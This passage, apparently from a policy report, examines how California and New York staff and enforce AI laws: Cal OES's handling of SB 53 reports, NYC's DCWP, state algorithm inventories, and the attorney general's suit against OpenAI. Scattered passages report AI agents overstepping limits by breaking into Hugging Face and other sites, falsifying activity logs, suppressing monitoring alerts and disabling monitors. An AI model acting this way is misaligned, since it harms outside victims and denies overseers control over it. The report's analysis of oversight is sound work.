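This was wrong. CalMatters pointed out at the time that California used algorithms to predict whether prisoners would commit more crimes, and that it had used predictive technology in denying unemployment benefits to 600,000 people. According to an opinion article in CalMatters (2026), its authors requested the department's data under the public-records law and received one spreadsheet, with "no" next to each agency, and no evidence that the department had asked anything further.

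The answer changed a year later, when the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use, one in development and one abandoned trial across four agencies. The prison system uses three. One scores people from 1 to 5 on how likely they are to be arrested for a felony within three years of release, and a score of 5 bars a prisoner from the state's community reentry programs. Another listed system, at the Employment Development Department, checks unemployment claims for fraud. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the new list includes systems that the state had failed to report the year before.

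Between the two inventories, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organization, published an explanation of why the first one failed. In *“Going Back to Cali” for AI Governance Lessons*, Siegel Singh (2026) argues that an inventory like this works only if people with technical skills carry it out. In her view, legislatures keep relying on agency employees to protect the public by carrying out complex technology laws, though these employees lack the expertise, colleagues and money to do so. She recommends that states hire technologists quickly, including people who have lost jobs in the federal government. She suggests that states with tight budgets use endowments or other private money to fund fellowships that place researchers in government.

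Siegel Singh's own evidence supports a somewhat different explanation. She writes that a simple Google search was enough to disprove the first inventory. If so, an employee without machine-learning expertise could have found the error, given the time and authority to call the prison system and question its "no". She also criticizes the procedure, which she describes as two rounds of emails. The department says it also sent weekly reminders before the deadline and one more afterwards to agencies that hadn't answered, but it doesn't describe anyone questioning an answer. Siegel Singh adds that federal agencies left many uses of AI out of their own early inventories, even though they had much more support.

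Technical knowledge would have helped with less obvious systems. Siegel Singh lists seven examples of automation that contradict the state's answer, but only the unemployment fraud tool appears in the second inventory. Her other examples include a chatbot for students applying for financial aid and software that helps tax officials answer questions. Whether these are high-risk depends on both what the software does and how one reads the statute. The department notes that the six areas named in the law don't include taxes. An inventory could list too many systems if an engineer compiled it without knowing the legal definition, or too few if a lawyer compiled it without understanding the software.

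The second inventory was better, but more checking by the department explains little of the improvement. Staff interviewed agencies that had reported a system and asked whether its features were switched on, whom it affected and whether its output led directly to a decision. Because they didn't interview agencies that had answered "no", the interviews could only shorten the list, and six agencies did withdraw systems they had first reported. The newly listed systems must have come from agencies changing their own answers, perhaps because the instructions were clearer or because the press coverage had embarrassed them. Each agency still makes the final decision about its own systems.

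New York City's inventory of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. The city relies on its agencies to report the tools they use, according to a City & State (2026) article about another audit by the state comptroller.

### A regulator that added specialists

Since those audits, New York City has begun to strengthen DCWP. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 positions to the agency's staff of 450, an increase of about 16 percent. On 16 September 2026, Levine announced a Research and Analytics Division with 36 data scientists, technologists and economists and an initial budget of $4 million. Six days later, the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over violations of its delivery worker laws, with about $115 million going to more than 260,000 workers.

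The settlement is hard to credit to the new specialists, because six days is far too short to build and settle a case of that size. Some members of the division may have worked on it earlier in other roles. But most of the added positions belong to the fiscal year 2027 budget, and the agency had become more aggressive well before then. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* dates the change in priorities to the first days after Mamdani and Levine took office in January 2026. That same month, DCWP sued the delivery company Motoclick and its chief executive for failing to pay the minimum wage.

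In March, the mayor's preliminary budget still proposed cutting DCWP's funding from $81.7 million to $74.7 million. New leadership therefore changed what the agency did even though its budget was under threat. This suggests that political will explains at least part of why DCWP went from finding one problem in 32 companies to taking on DoorDash.

The specialists may matter more from now on. DoorDash has to set up a system that lets workers send details of their trips directly to DCWP, and the new division will search them for violations. Investigators and lawyers couldn't easily do that by hand for 260,000 people. In a 2026 DCWP job posting, a technologist's duties also include helping investigators and attorneys work out what data and technical documents they need from a company, then dealing with the company's technical staff until it delivers them. An attorney general who subpoenas an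 AI developer would need the same kind of help.

A fairer test would give the new division a task that DCWP has already done badly. Its staff could review a new set of bias audits, and state auditors could then check their work. The city could compare the result with the earlier one, when DCWP found one problem and the auditors found 17. This comparison still wouldn't separate the effect of new staff from the effect of new procedures, because DCWP has promised to improve both its reviews and its use of outside technical advice.

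### What carries over to frontier AI laws

Some of New York City's difficulties came from the number of employers it had to oversee, but the frontier AI laws cover perhaps a dozen large developers. If each sends a state four internal-use risk summaries a year, the state receives 48, or about one a week. Two or three people who understood the summaries could read that many carefully. DCWP's six-month backlog is therefore a poor guide to what will happen at a frontier AI office, where the skill of the staff will matter more than their number.

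Finding the regulated companies should also be easier than it was in New York City, which had no list of employers that used hiring software. New York State and Illinois require large frontier developers to register. An official might still have to find out whether a smaller company has crossed the computing threshold, but there are few companies to ask.

Enforcing the frontier AI laws carries almost the same risk of accepting a company's "no". A developer is the first to decide whether an event counts as a critical safety incident, just as an employer decides whether its software falls under Local Law 144. If California's first public summary shows no incidents, there may have been none, or developers may have read the definition narrowly and nobody questioned them. California's first inventory got a 97 percent response rate but still produced a worthless answer, because the state followed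 up with those who didn't respond and not with those who answered "no". A frontier AI office could avoid that mistake by asking developers to explain why events already in the news didn't qualify. This requires persistence and a good knowledge of the statute more than a large staff.

DCWP did not use its arrangement with the technology office, and the same could happen in any state that plans to borrow experts from another agency. An agency with few specialists of its own may not recognize when it needs one, and busy employees tend to skip optional steps. A written rule would make expert review mandatory, for example by requiring the agency to send every internal-use summary to a technical reader. States can also copy the comptroller's test calls by sending test reports through their incident reporting forms. Incidents should be rare, so a broken form could otherwise go unnoticed for a long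 time.

But good procedures would accomplish less under the frontier AI laws than they would have in New York City. Local Law 144 and its rules specify what a bias audit has to calculate, so a careful generalist can find many of the gaps in one. A frontier developer chooses its own tests and danger thresholds, and a generalist can't tell whether they are any good. The case for hiring specialists is therefore stronger for these laws than the record of the two older laws alone suggests.

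It will also be harder to tell whether the specialists are doing well. The state comptroller was able to expose DCWP's weak reviews because it could recheck the same 32 companies, whose bias audits were public. A frontier AI office may go years without finding a clear violation, and a low count could mean either that companies are complying or that staff are missing violations. Independent experts could check the office's conclusions by reading the same documents, but the most revealing ones are confidential.

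## How has California's emergency services office taken on the work?

In California, the confidential documents go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), an agency known mainly for its work on wildfires and earthquakes. By August 2026, Cal OES had opened a secure portal and briefed developers on the law, but it was still writing its procedures for responding to a serious report. The governor had asked the legislature for two positions for the work.

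### Why an emergency agency has the job

Cal OES coordinates the local, state and federal response to major disasters, then helps communities recover and secures federal aid. Its proposed budget for 2026-27 is $3 billion, with 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) for a hearing on 5 March. About $2.4 billion of the budget is for grants and disaster funding.

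Cal OES also carries out the state's homeland security strategy, which includes overseeing the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the August hearing on AI incidents, describes Cal-CSIC as the state's central hub for cybersecurity. The center's staff share intelligence about threats with other governments, universities and companies, coordinate the response to cyberattacks, and assess risks to critical infrastructure. SB 53 assigns duties to Cal OES as a whole, and Cal OES gave them to Cal-CSIC. The center is part of the Homeland Security Division under Jonathan Snow, who spoke for the agency at the hearing.

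The legislature seems to have chosen Cal OES because it expected the reports to be about emergencies. In its analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described incident reporting as a way to track severe events and deal with them promptly. Cal OES also already had a related task under *Government Code section 11549.65*, which requires it to analyze, as appropriate, how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties, and to send the legislature a summary every year. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes some of the same threats.

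Amendments to SB 53 then narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, according to a bill analysis published by the California Legislature, so Cal OES will receive fewer incident reports. The amendments also gave it the internal-use summaries, so an agency that lawmakers picked to respond to emergencies will also have to read technical documents regularly.

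### What the portal takes in

According to Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to the portal, both frontier developers and members of the public can file confidentially. The page lists two kinds of submission: critical safety incidents and summaries of risk from internal use. In practice, only large frontier developers have summaries to file, so a member of the public would use the portal to report an incident.

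The page offers little help in deciding whether to file. It quotes the section of the law on internal-use summaries and refers readers to the bill for everything else, including the meaning of "critical safety incident". A developer's lawyers can work from the bill, but a network administrator who thinks an AI model has broken into a hospital's computers would probably struggle to tell from the statute's definitions whether to report it to Cal OES.

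The public can't use records requests to obtain anything a developer files, but the California Legislature allowed Cal OES to share incident reports within the state and with the federal government. Federal access matters because an attack by a model is likely to cross state lines, and California has no authority over a victim's network in Texas or Germany.

### Two positions and $618,000

The governor's budget proposed two positions and $618,000 a year from the General Fund, the state's main account, for Cal OES's work under SB 53. That is $309,000 per position, but budget requests of this kind normally cover benefits, equipment and overhead as well as salaries, and some of this money may pay for building and running the portal. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee agenda gives only the total.

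The two positions amount to about 0.1 percent of the agency's workforce. On the same page, the governor asked for three positions and $668,000 a year to help cities and counties plan for rescuing pets during evacuations. The pet program has more groups to serve, since hundreds of local governments need such plans and perhaps a dozen developers will file under SB 53. Two people could handle that many filings, but whether they could judge the contents depends on their expertise. Their only stated purpose in the request is to set up the two reporting channels. A one-paragraph budget item could easily leave out the analysis, but an employee who can build a secure web form may not be able to tell whether a developer ran a weak test.

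Legislators voted on SB 53 without an estimate of its cost to Cal OES. The administration told the subcommittee that late amendments had kept the agency's costs out of the bill's fiscal analysis. Committee staff found that the agency's requests for two other new laws and the Justice Department's request for eight positions under SB 53 were roughly in line with earlier estimates, but Cal OES's share of the SB 53 work was an exception. Nobody had publicly worked out how much reading the law would create or what kind of person should do it.

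Cal OES's duties began on 1 January 2026, but its new funding didn't arrive until the budget year began on 1 July, so for six months the agency had to rely on staff and money it already had. A developer on the default three-month schedule would have had to submit two internal-use summaries in that time.

It is unconfirmed whether the final budget included the two positions. On 5 March, committee staff recommended holding the request open, which postponed the decision. The legislature passed its budget on 15 June and took up changes to it two weeks later, according to an agenda from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee (2026). The request probably survived, because the governor backed it and the staff didn't object to its size. It is also unconfirmed whether anyone holds the jobs. Snow described Cal-CSIC's work on SB 53 in testimony in August but didn't mention any new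 employees.

Cal OES may also get technical help from the California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit that places scientists in state government. The council's *AI Science Advisor to California Governor's Office of Emergency Services* (2026) is a job notice, posted in April, for an expert whom the council would place inside the agency. The council describes the advisor position as the most senior of its kind and promised to advertise more junior AI residencies soon.

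An adviser like this could tell Cal OES which questions to ask a developer and which outside specialists to call. But according to the notice, the job is to support decisions "at the highest levels of California's AI governance efforts", which may leave little time for reading quarterly summaries. SB 53's need-to-know rule might also prevent an adviser placed by an outside nonprofit from seeing the summaries. No appointment has been confirmed for this job or for the two budgeted positions.

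### What happens to a document after it arrives

Incident reports have to reach people who can act on them. For ordinary cyberattacks, Cal-CSIC already has contacts at the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Snow told the August hearing, more than seven months after the law took effect, that the center was establishing standard procedures for reports of extreme AI risk, so that the state would have clear response options and the right agencies would take part, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. The center presumably has yet to settle what to do when the intruder is a company's own model, or when a report concerns a biological weapon and needs to reach people in public health.

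Snow had a narrower view of the internal-use summaries. He said they would help Cal-CSIC identify "risk patterns which threat actors may seek to exploit". This is a natural reading for a cybersecurity specialist, and a useful one, because a developer's description of its own weak points could show what a foreign intelligence service might attack. But the summaries are mainly meant to describe what the developer's models could do when its own employees use them. A reader looking for openings for hackers might skip a paragraph about a model that behaves differently when it detects monitoring. Snow did understand the difference in another context, when he told legislators that the summer's incidents had no attacker and that no human had directed them.

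By early December, a developer on the default schedule should have sent three summaries. Cal OES hasn't confirmed how many it has received, and Snow said only that it "can receive" them.

The first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's list of reports that agencies owe the legislature. It must cover the critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed since its previous report, so the first one will cover all of 2026. Cal OES must anonymize and combine the information, so a year with one or two incidents might produce little more than a number. The report doesn't have to cover internal-use summaries, so it wouldn't have to show how closely Cal OES read them, or whether it read them at all.

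Legislators would learn more if Cal OES also counted the submissions it judged not to meet the definition. Ten such submissions and no qualifying incidents would suggest that the definition is too narrow, while no submissions at all would suggest that developers aren't using the portal.

Cal OES's only rulemaking power is to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then satisfy SB 53's incident-reporting section by declaring that it will follow the federal standard and doing so, but failing to meet that standard would violate the state law. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so by designating one, Cal OES could lose incident reports it would otherwise receive.

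Someone would have to compare the two sets of definitions and decide, for example, whether a federal rule that covers cyberattacks but not deception by a model is equivalent. There has been little to compare so far. Snow told the hearing that the federal government had not yet provided a national framework for catastrophic AI risk.

### What is known about reports in 2026

At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan, the privacy committee's chair, asked Snow whether any reports had come in through the portal. He didn't answer yes or no before she moved on, but said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents and on sharing information. He also said OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face hadn't met SB 53's threshold.

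In his prepared statement, he said that the state's information about the break-ins by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta systems came from voluntary public disclosure, not from a legal reporting duty. So by 10 August, probably none of the three had filed a critical safety incident report about those events, though a developer could still have reported something else. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson had told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies, but the company didn't specify which ones.

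Cal-CSIC responded to the incidents by briefing frontier developers on their duties under SB 53, with more meetings to follow. The briefings were sensible but would have been more useful in January. If the state first explained the 15-day deadline to a developer in August, that developer may have spent seven months applying its own interpretation of the law.

The hearing also raises doubts about how carefully anyone had read the definition of a reportable incident. Bauer-Kahan listed the tests she thought an incident had to pass: the computing threshold, the company's spending, and either death or injury to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Snow didn't correct her. Her list omitted deception, the one category that might have fitted the Hugging Face breach, and so did the background paper that committee staff had prepared for the hearing. Cal OES may have privately considered deception and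 ruled it out, but nobody at the hearing asked Snow how it had done so, and he didn't explain.

It is also not known whether Cal OES looked at the question again after METR described falsified activity logs later that month. A spokesperson told Mission Local only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the law. Mission Local also reported, citing Reuters, that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local thought SB 53 didn't cover that incident or the ones at Anthropic and Meta. Cal OES has made no public finding on any of them.

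Outsiders therefore can't tell whether developers are complying. Bauer-Kahan told the hearing it was unclear whether any were, and she thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. Snow said Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature if they needed to change.

Cal OES could have answered her question with just the number of reports, which would normally reveal nothing about any one company. But even that might have been awkward in August, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both in the news for break-ins and "one report" would have pointed to one of the two. This reason for caution will be weaker by the end of the year, because a yearly total could include incidents that the press never heard about.

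### Is Cal OES the right agency?

The case for Cal OES is strongest during an ongoing incident. Its warning center operates around the clock, so a developer that discovers at 3 a.m. that a model is attacking a power company can reach someone whose job is to respond. Cal-CSIC can then pass technical details to the FBI and CISA and warn other likely victims. It has bought a statewide membership in the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which governments exchange warnings about cyberattacks, and it scans organizations' systems for weaknesses for free on request. An office of AI researchers would need years to build those relationships. The incidents of 2026 were also computer break-ins, which Cal-CSIC understands well.

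The main objection is that Cal-CSIC specializes in defending networks, and nothing in its public record shows experience in evaluating AI models. Almost no state agency could have shown such experience in 2025. The Department of Technology runs computer systems and the attorney general employs lawyers, so the legislature's real alternative was to create a new office with staff who understood models, as New York has done.

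Cal-CSIC also has much other AI work, most of it more visible than reading confidential summaries. Assembly Bill 979, a 2025 law by Jacqui Irwin, who co-chaired the August hearing, requires the center to write a California Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. Snow described the playbook as setting out ways for the cybersecurity and AI communities to share information, and said in August that it was still in development. The governor also proposed two positions for the playbook, with $717,000 in the first year and $463,000 in the second. The 2026-27 amount is about $100,000 more than the request for SB 53, though the SB 53 money would continue every year.

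On the morning of the hearing, Governor Newsom also announced the AI Cyber Defense Program. According to MeriTalk, it will operate within Cal-CSIC, use AI to find vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to incidents, and give local governments and infrastructure operators access to advanced tools. The California Governor's Office (2026) presents it as an expansion of the center's role. Snow also described efforts to reach more than 1,300 water districts, many of them small, after attacks on water systems in other states.

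These projects could help with the SB 53 work by bringing people who understand AI into the center. An analyst who uses a frontier model every day to look for software flaws will have a better idea of what such models can do. But the projects also compete for the same people's attention. A water district under attack needs help immediately, while an internal-use summary can wait a month with no obvious consequence. The agency also handles other emergencies, and in a bad fire season its managers will have little time to check that staff have read the third-quarter filings.

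The center's relationship with the companies is another complication, because Anthropic and OpenAI have to report to Cal OES under SB 53 while also providing or offering their models to the state. In June the California Governor's Office (2026) announced that Cal OES and the Department of Technology were working together to use Anthropic's Claude to scan and patch state software. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the state's security operations center had quickly found 40 vulnerabilities with the company's models. John Lindsay of OpenAI said at the same hearing that his company had offered officials in several states, including California, up to $1 million in free use of its models for cyber evaluations.

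Cal OES decides whether to refer an incident to another agency, and it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that supply its defensive tools. There is no evidence that this has influenced a decision, and the state would be foolish to refuse good tools. But the pressure would be lower if incident reports were read by someone who had no part in buying or using the tools, even if that person also worked at Cal OES.

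Cal OES's replacement of the state's 9-1-1 system gives some evidence of how the agency handles technical projects. It first requested money in 2018-19 and expected to finish by 2022, at a cost of $132 million over five years and $40 million a year to operate. It now expects to finish in 2030. The state has spent $456.6 million since 2019, mostly on monthly operating charges. Cal OES divided the state into regions and used four vendors, then paused the project in late 2024 after dispatch centers reported outages and lost or misrouted calls. Only 23 of about 450 centers had begun moving voice calls to the new network. The agency later concluded that having four vendors had complicated the transition and troubleshooting.

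Little of that engineering trouble should carry over to SB 53, because the 9-1-1 system handles more than 25 million calls a year and the portal may handle a few dozen documents. The more relevant problem is what Cal OES told the legislature. Committee staff wrote that its earlier updates had left out or understated significant challenges. The Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, complained that the agency hadn't explained the costs of its new plan or the alternatives it had considered. Legislators eventually learned about the 9-1-1 failures because dispatchers noticed missing calls and reporters wrote about them. Under SB 53, nobody is in the dispatchers' position to notice if Cal OES misjudges an incident report or leaves the summaries unread.

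## Who investigates violations and advises on changes in California?

Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue developers for penalties under SB 53. He runs the California Department of Justice, which is separate from Cal OES, and Cal OES can't punish violations itself. By early December 2026, the department had brought no known case under SB 53. It sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, apparently under older laws, and that case is the best guide so far to how an SB 53 case would proceed. The Department of Technology advises legislators on which models and companies SB 53 should cover.

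### How a suspicion reaches the attorney general

Cal OES can choose whether to send an incident report to the attorney general. Protected employees report directly to the attorney general, who may share their reports with Cal OES. Each agency therefore starts with only part of the confidential evidence, and its staff have to recognize when the other agency needs it. For example, if an employee warns the attorney general that a developer concealed an incident, only Cal OES can check whether the developer reported it.

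If a Cal OES analyst concludes from an internal-use risk summary that the developer skipped a promised test, SB 53 does not make clear whether the analyst may show the summary to a Justice Department lawyer. The attorney general could demand the same document from the developer, but only if someone in his office knew it was worth requesting. A written agreement on what Cal OES staff may tell the department's lawyers would help, and the agencies could write it without hiring anyone.

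Few employees may report violations. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects. An engineer who trains models and happens to learn of a concealed incident might not qualify for SB 53's protections, although California's general whistleblower law also protects employees who report lawbreaking to the government.

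Journalists, watchdog groups and the public also raise suspicions of violations. Members of the public can't sue for SB 53's penalties themselves. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. The coalition can't be relying on SB 53's penalty clause.

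### From suspicion to penalty

Lawyers and technologists have different jobs at each stage of a case.

| Stage | Lawyer | Technologist |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | Decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law | Judges whether the technical claim is plausible |
| Document demand | Drafts a subpoena that will hold up in court | Lists the records to request, such as test plans, activity logs and monitoring alerts |
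| Analysis | Questions employees about what they knew and when | Reconstructs what the models did and compares it with the company's account |
| Complaint | Matches the facts to each element of the law | Corrects technical errors that the company could exploit |
| Court | Argues the case or negotiates a settlement | Helps prepare expert witnesses and assesses whether proposed safeguards would work |

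Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face breach in September 2026. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence. By then he was also asking about other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

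California and OpenAI disagree about how much information the company provided. *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes the complaint, via CyberScoop, as saying the state received "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate. The company chooses what to present in a briefing, while an investigator with the original logs can check whether the briefing was accurate.

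Much of the technical analysis therefore probably remains to be done. Bonta's most striking figure, that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, came from OpenAI. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's office blurs this distinction by describing the Hugging Face breach as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents".

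A technologist would have to sort those cases by what each agent did. An agent that ran a forbidden command inside a test machine is much less alarming than one that broke into a government database, but a company might record both as a loss of control. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. The state disagrees and points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. Someone judging that dispute would need to know what data the agent reached, how it got in and how long OpenAI took to notice.

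Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court, less than three months after opening the formal investigation and about seven weeks after the subpoena. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). It names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants.

The lawsuit could also produce the evidence that the subpoena didn't, because during discovery each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom Myrow interviewed, thinks this could lead to a fuller account of what happened, and that a judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better. Myrow points out that the public may learn little if the parties settle before trial.

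### Why the case isn't an SB 53 case

IBTimes UK describes two claims in the complaint. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and letting agents into other organizations' systems without permission. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a large number of people. Neither IBTimes UK nor Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53.

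Bonta had good reasons to use the older laws. Cal OES had already said that the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, so claiming that OpenAI should have reported it would have put two state agencies in conflict. The unfair competition claim can also cover misleading statements about testing in general, which SB 53's narrower ban on false statements might not.

Under the older laws, a court can also order a company to change how it works, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't provide for. Bonta wants the judge to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

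Bonta is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company misled, which could make the total far higher.

One allegation in the complaint does resemble an SB 53 violation. Bonta wrote that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". According to the Associated Press, he also cited the company's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such behavior could fall into SB 53's deception category. If the agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for tests designed to provoke such behavior wouldn't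 apply, so their behavior may be a stronger candidate for a reportable incident than the Hugging Face breach.

It might still not qualify, because an agent can disable a monitor without deceiving anyone, and the event would also have to show materially increased catastrophic risk. Neither the state nor OpenAI has said publicly whether the company reported the event to Cal OES.

The suit is some evidence against the idea that California can't act without more AI specialists. Bonta's office sued one of the world's leading AI companies within months, apparently without much of the evidence it had asked for. It was also willing to sue despite the AI industry's importance to the state's finances. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI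 and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus.

But the attorney general didn't have to discover this breach, because the companies and outside investigators had already published the details. If the only evidence of a broken promise were in a confidential summary, someone at Cal OES would have to recognize it before he could learn of it. Winning the case may also take more expertise than filing it did, since OpenAI can call its own engineers to explain the logs.

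### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first known public allegation under SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

It was the first model that OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, meaning it might help someone cause significant harm through hacking. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with that rating from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

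OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had clarified the framework's ambiguous wording in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said the model hadn't shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

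A lawyer would start with the framework's wording, because it determines how much technical work the case needs. If the framework required the safeguards for every model with a high cyber rating, the state would only have to show that OpenAI hadn't applied them, and the model's autonomy wouldn't matter. The lawyer would also have to decide whether a company can settle an ambiguity in its framework with a report it publishes on the day of release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

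If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on a technologist, who would examine whether the substitute tests measured long-range autonomy, whether the model had enough time and suitable tools to show it, and whether anyone at OpenAI had seen the model work independently for longer than the tests suggested it could. An expert could reasonably find the tests weak and still be unable to prove that the model had long-range autonomy. That might not be enough for the state, which would have the burden of proof.

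The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No known enforcement action had followed by early December. The office may have investigated and agreed with OpenAI, or may still be investigating. It may also have lacked the staff to look closely, since the governor's proposed funding for its SB 53 work didn't start until July.

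The allegation was in some ways an easy test for the state because the framework and the safety report were both public. A lawyer could have compared them without a subpoena or help from Cal OES. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

### Eight positions and a promise of technologists

The governor's budget proposed eight positions for the Justice Department's SB 53 work, with $2.2 million in 2026-27 and $2.1 million a year after that. That is four times as many as it proposed for Cal OES, but a tiny part of a department with 6,093 positions and a $1.3 billion budget. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee doesn't specify how many of the eight would be lawyers, investigators or technologists.

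The same list includes four positions and $1.2 million a year to enforce the state's AI labeling law. That law requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio, and AB 853 extended it to large online platforms and makers of recording devices, so it probably covers more companies than the frontier AI law, with half the enforcement staff. The smaller staff is defensible because an investigator can check a file for a label fairly quickly, while judging whether a developer followed its own safety framework could take months.

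The General Fund would pay for the SB 53 positions, while a fund that collects penalties from unfair competition cases would pay for the labeling staff. That penalty fund was projected to have only $1.9 million left in 2026-27 after lending the General Fund $280 million over two years. Penalties from the OpenAI lawsuit would normally go into the penalty fund, so a large judgment could help pay for the labeling work without adding to the SB 53 team's budget.

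Another request gives a rough idea of what eight people could do. The department asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling, plus money for outside financial and software consultants and expert witnesses. It expected this team to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people could handle roughly three to five cases at a time. That would be enough for the few violations alleged so far, though a case against a frontier developer could easily need more people than one against a gambling website.

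As with the Cal OES positions, it is unconfirmed whether the final budget included these eight. Anyone hired would join a department with a lot of other work, including new chatbot laws and more than 50 lawsuits against the federal government.

Bonta had earlier announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (2025). It is unconfirmed whether he hired any of them or whether they would fill some of the eight positions. The speed of the OpenAI suit doesn't show that he had hired them, because his lawyers could have drawn on published investigations and outside consultants.

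### SB 69 and the price of in-house expertise

In 2025, California legislators considered a more ambitious plan. SB 69, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required the Justice Department to set up a permanent program to build its own AI expertise. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) listed what this would involve:

- designating a team or office for legal and policy issues involving AI;
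- recruiting or training lawyers and technical staff with specialized knowledge of AI, machine learning and automated decision systems;
- working with universities, civil rights groups, technical experts and other state agencies;
- reporting to the legislature every year from 2027.

The department estimated that it would need 28 positions, costing $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million a year after that. The new staff would have worked in several parts of the department, including its consumer protection and criminal divisions, and on far more than frontier models. The estimate also included outside consultants to advise and train the new AI staff, so the department didn't expect the 28 hires to bring all the expertise it needed.

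Two policy committees had approved SB 69 by votes of 14 to 0 and 12 to 0. But the department said it couldn't carry out the bill without new money, and the Appropriations Committee considered it on 20 August 2025 along with many other AI bills. SB 69 seems not to have become law that year, since the Senate committee's March 2026 agenda doesn't list it among the newly enacted bills for which the department wanted money. Its final outcome is unconfirmed.

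The eight SB 53 positions would partly substitute for SB 69's staff at less than a third of the yearly cost. They may even serve SB 53 better, because all eight would work on that law, while SB 69's staff would have had many others to enforce. But SB 69 would also have required the department to recruit or train technical people. Without that requirement, the department could fill all eight positions with lawyers and support staff and hire outside experts for each case. That could work once a case exists, but the department would have no technical staff to read new frameworks and safety reports as they come out.

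### Who recommends changes to the law

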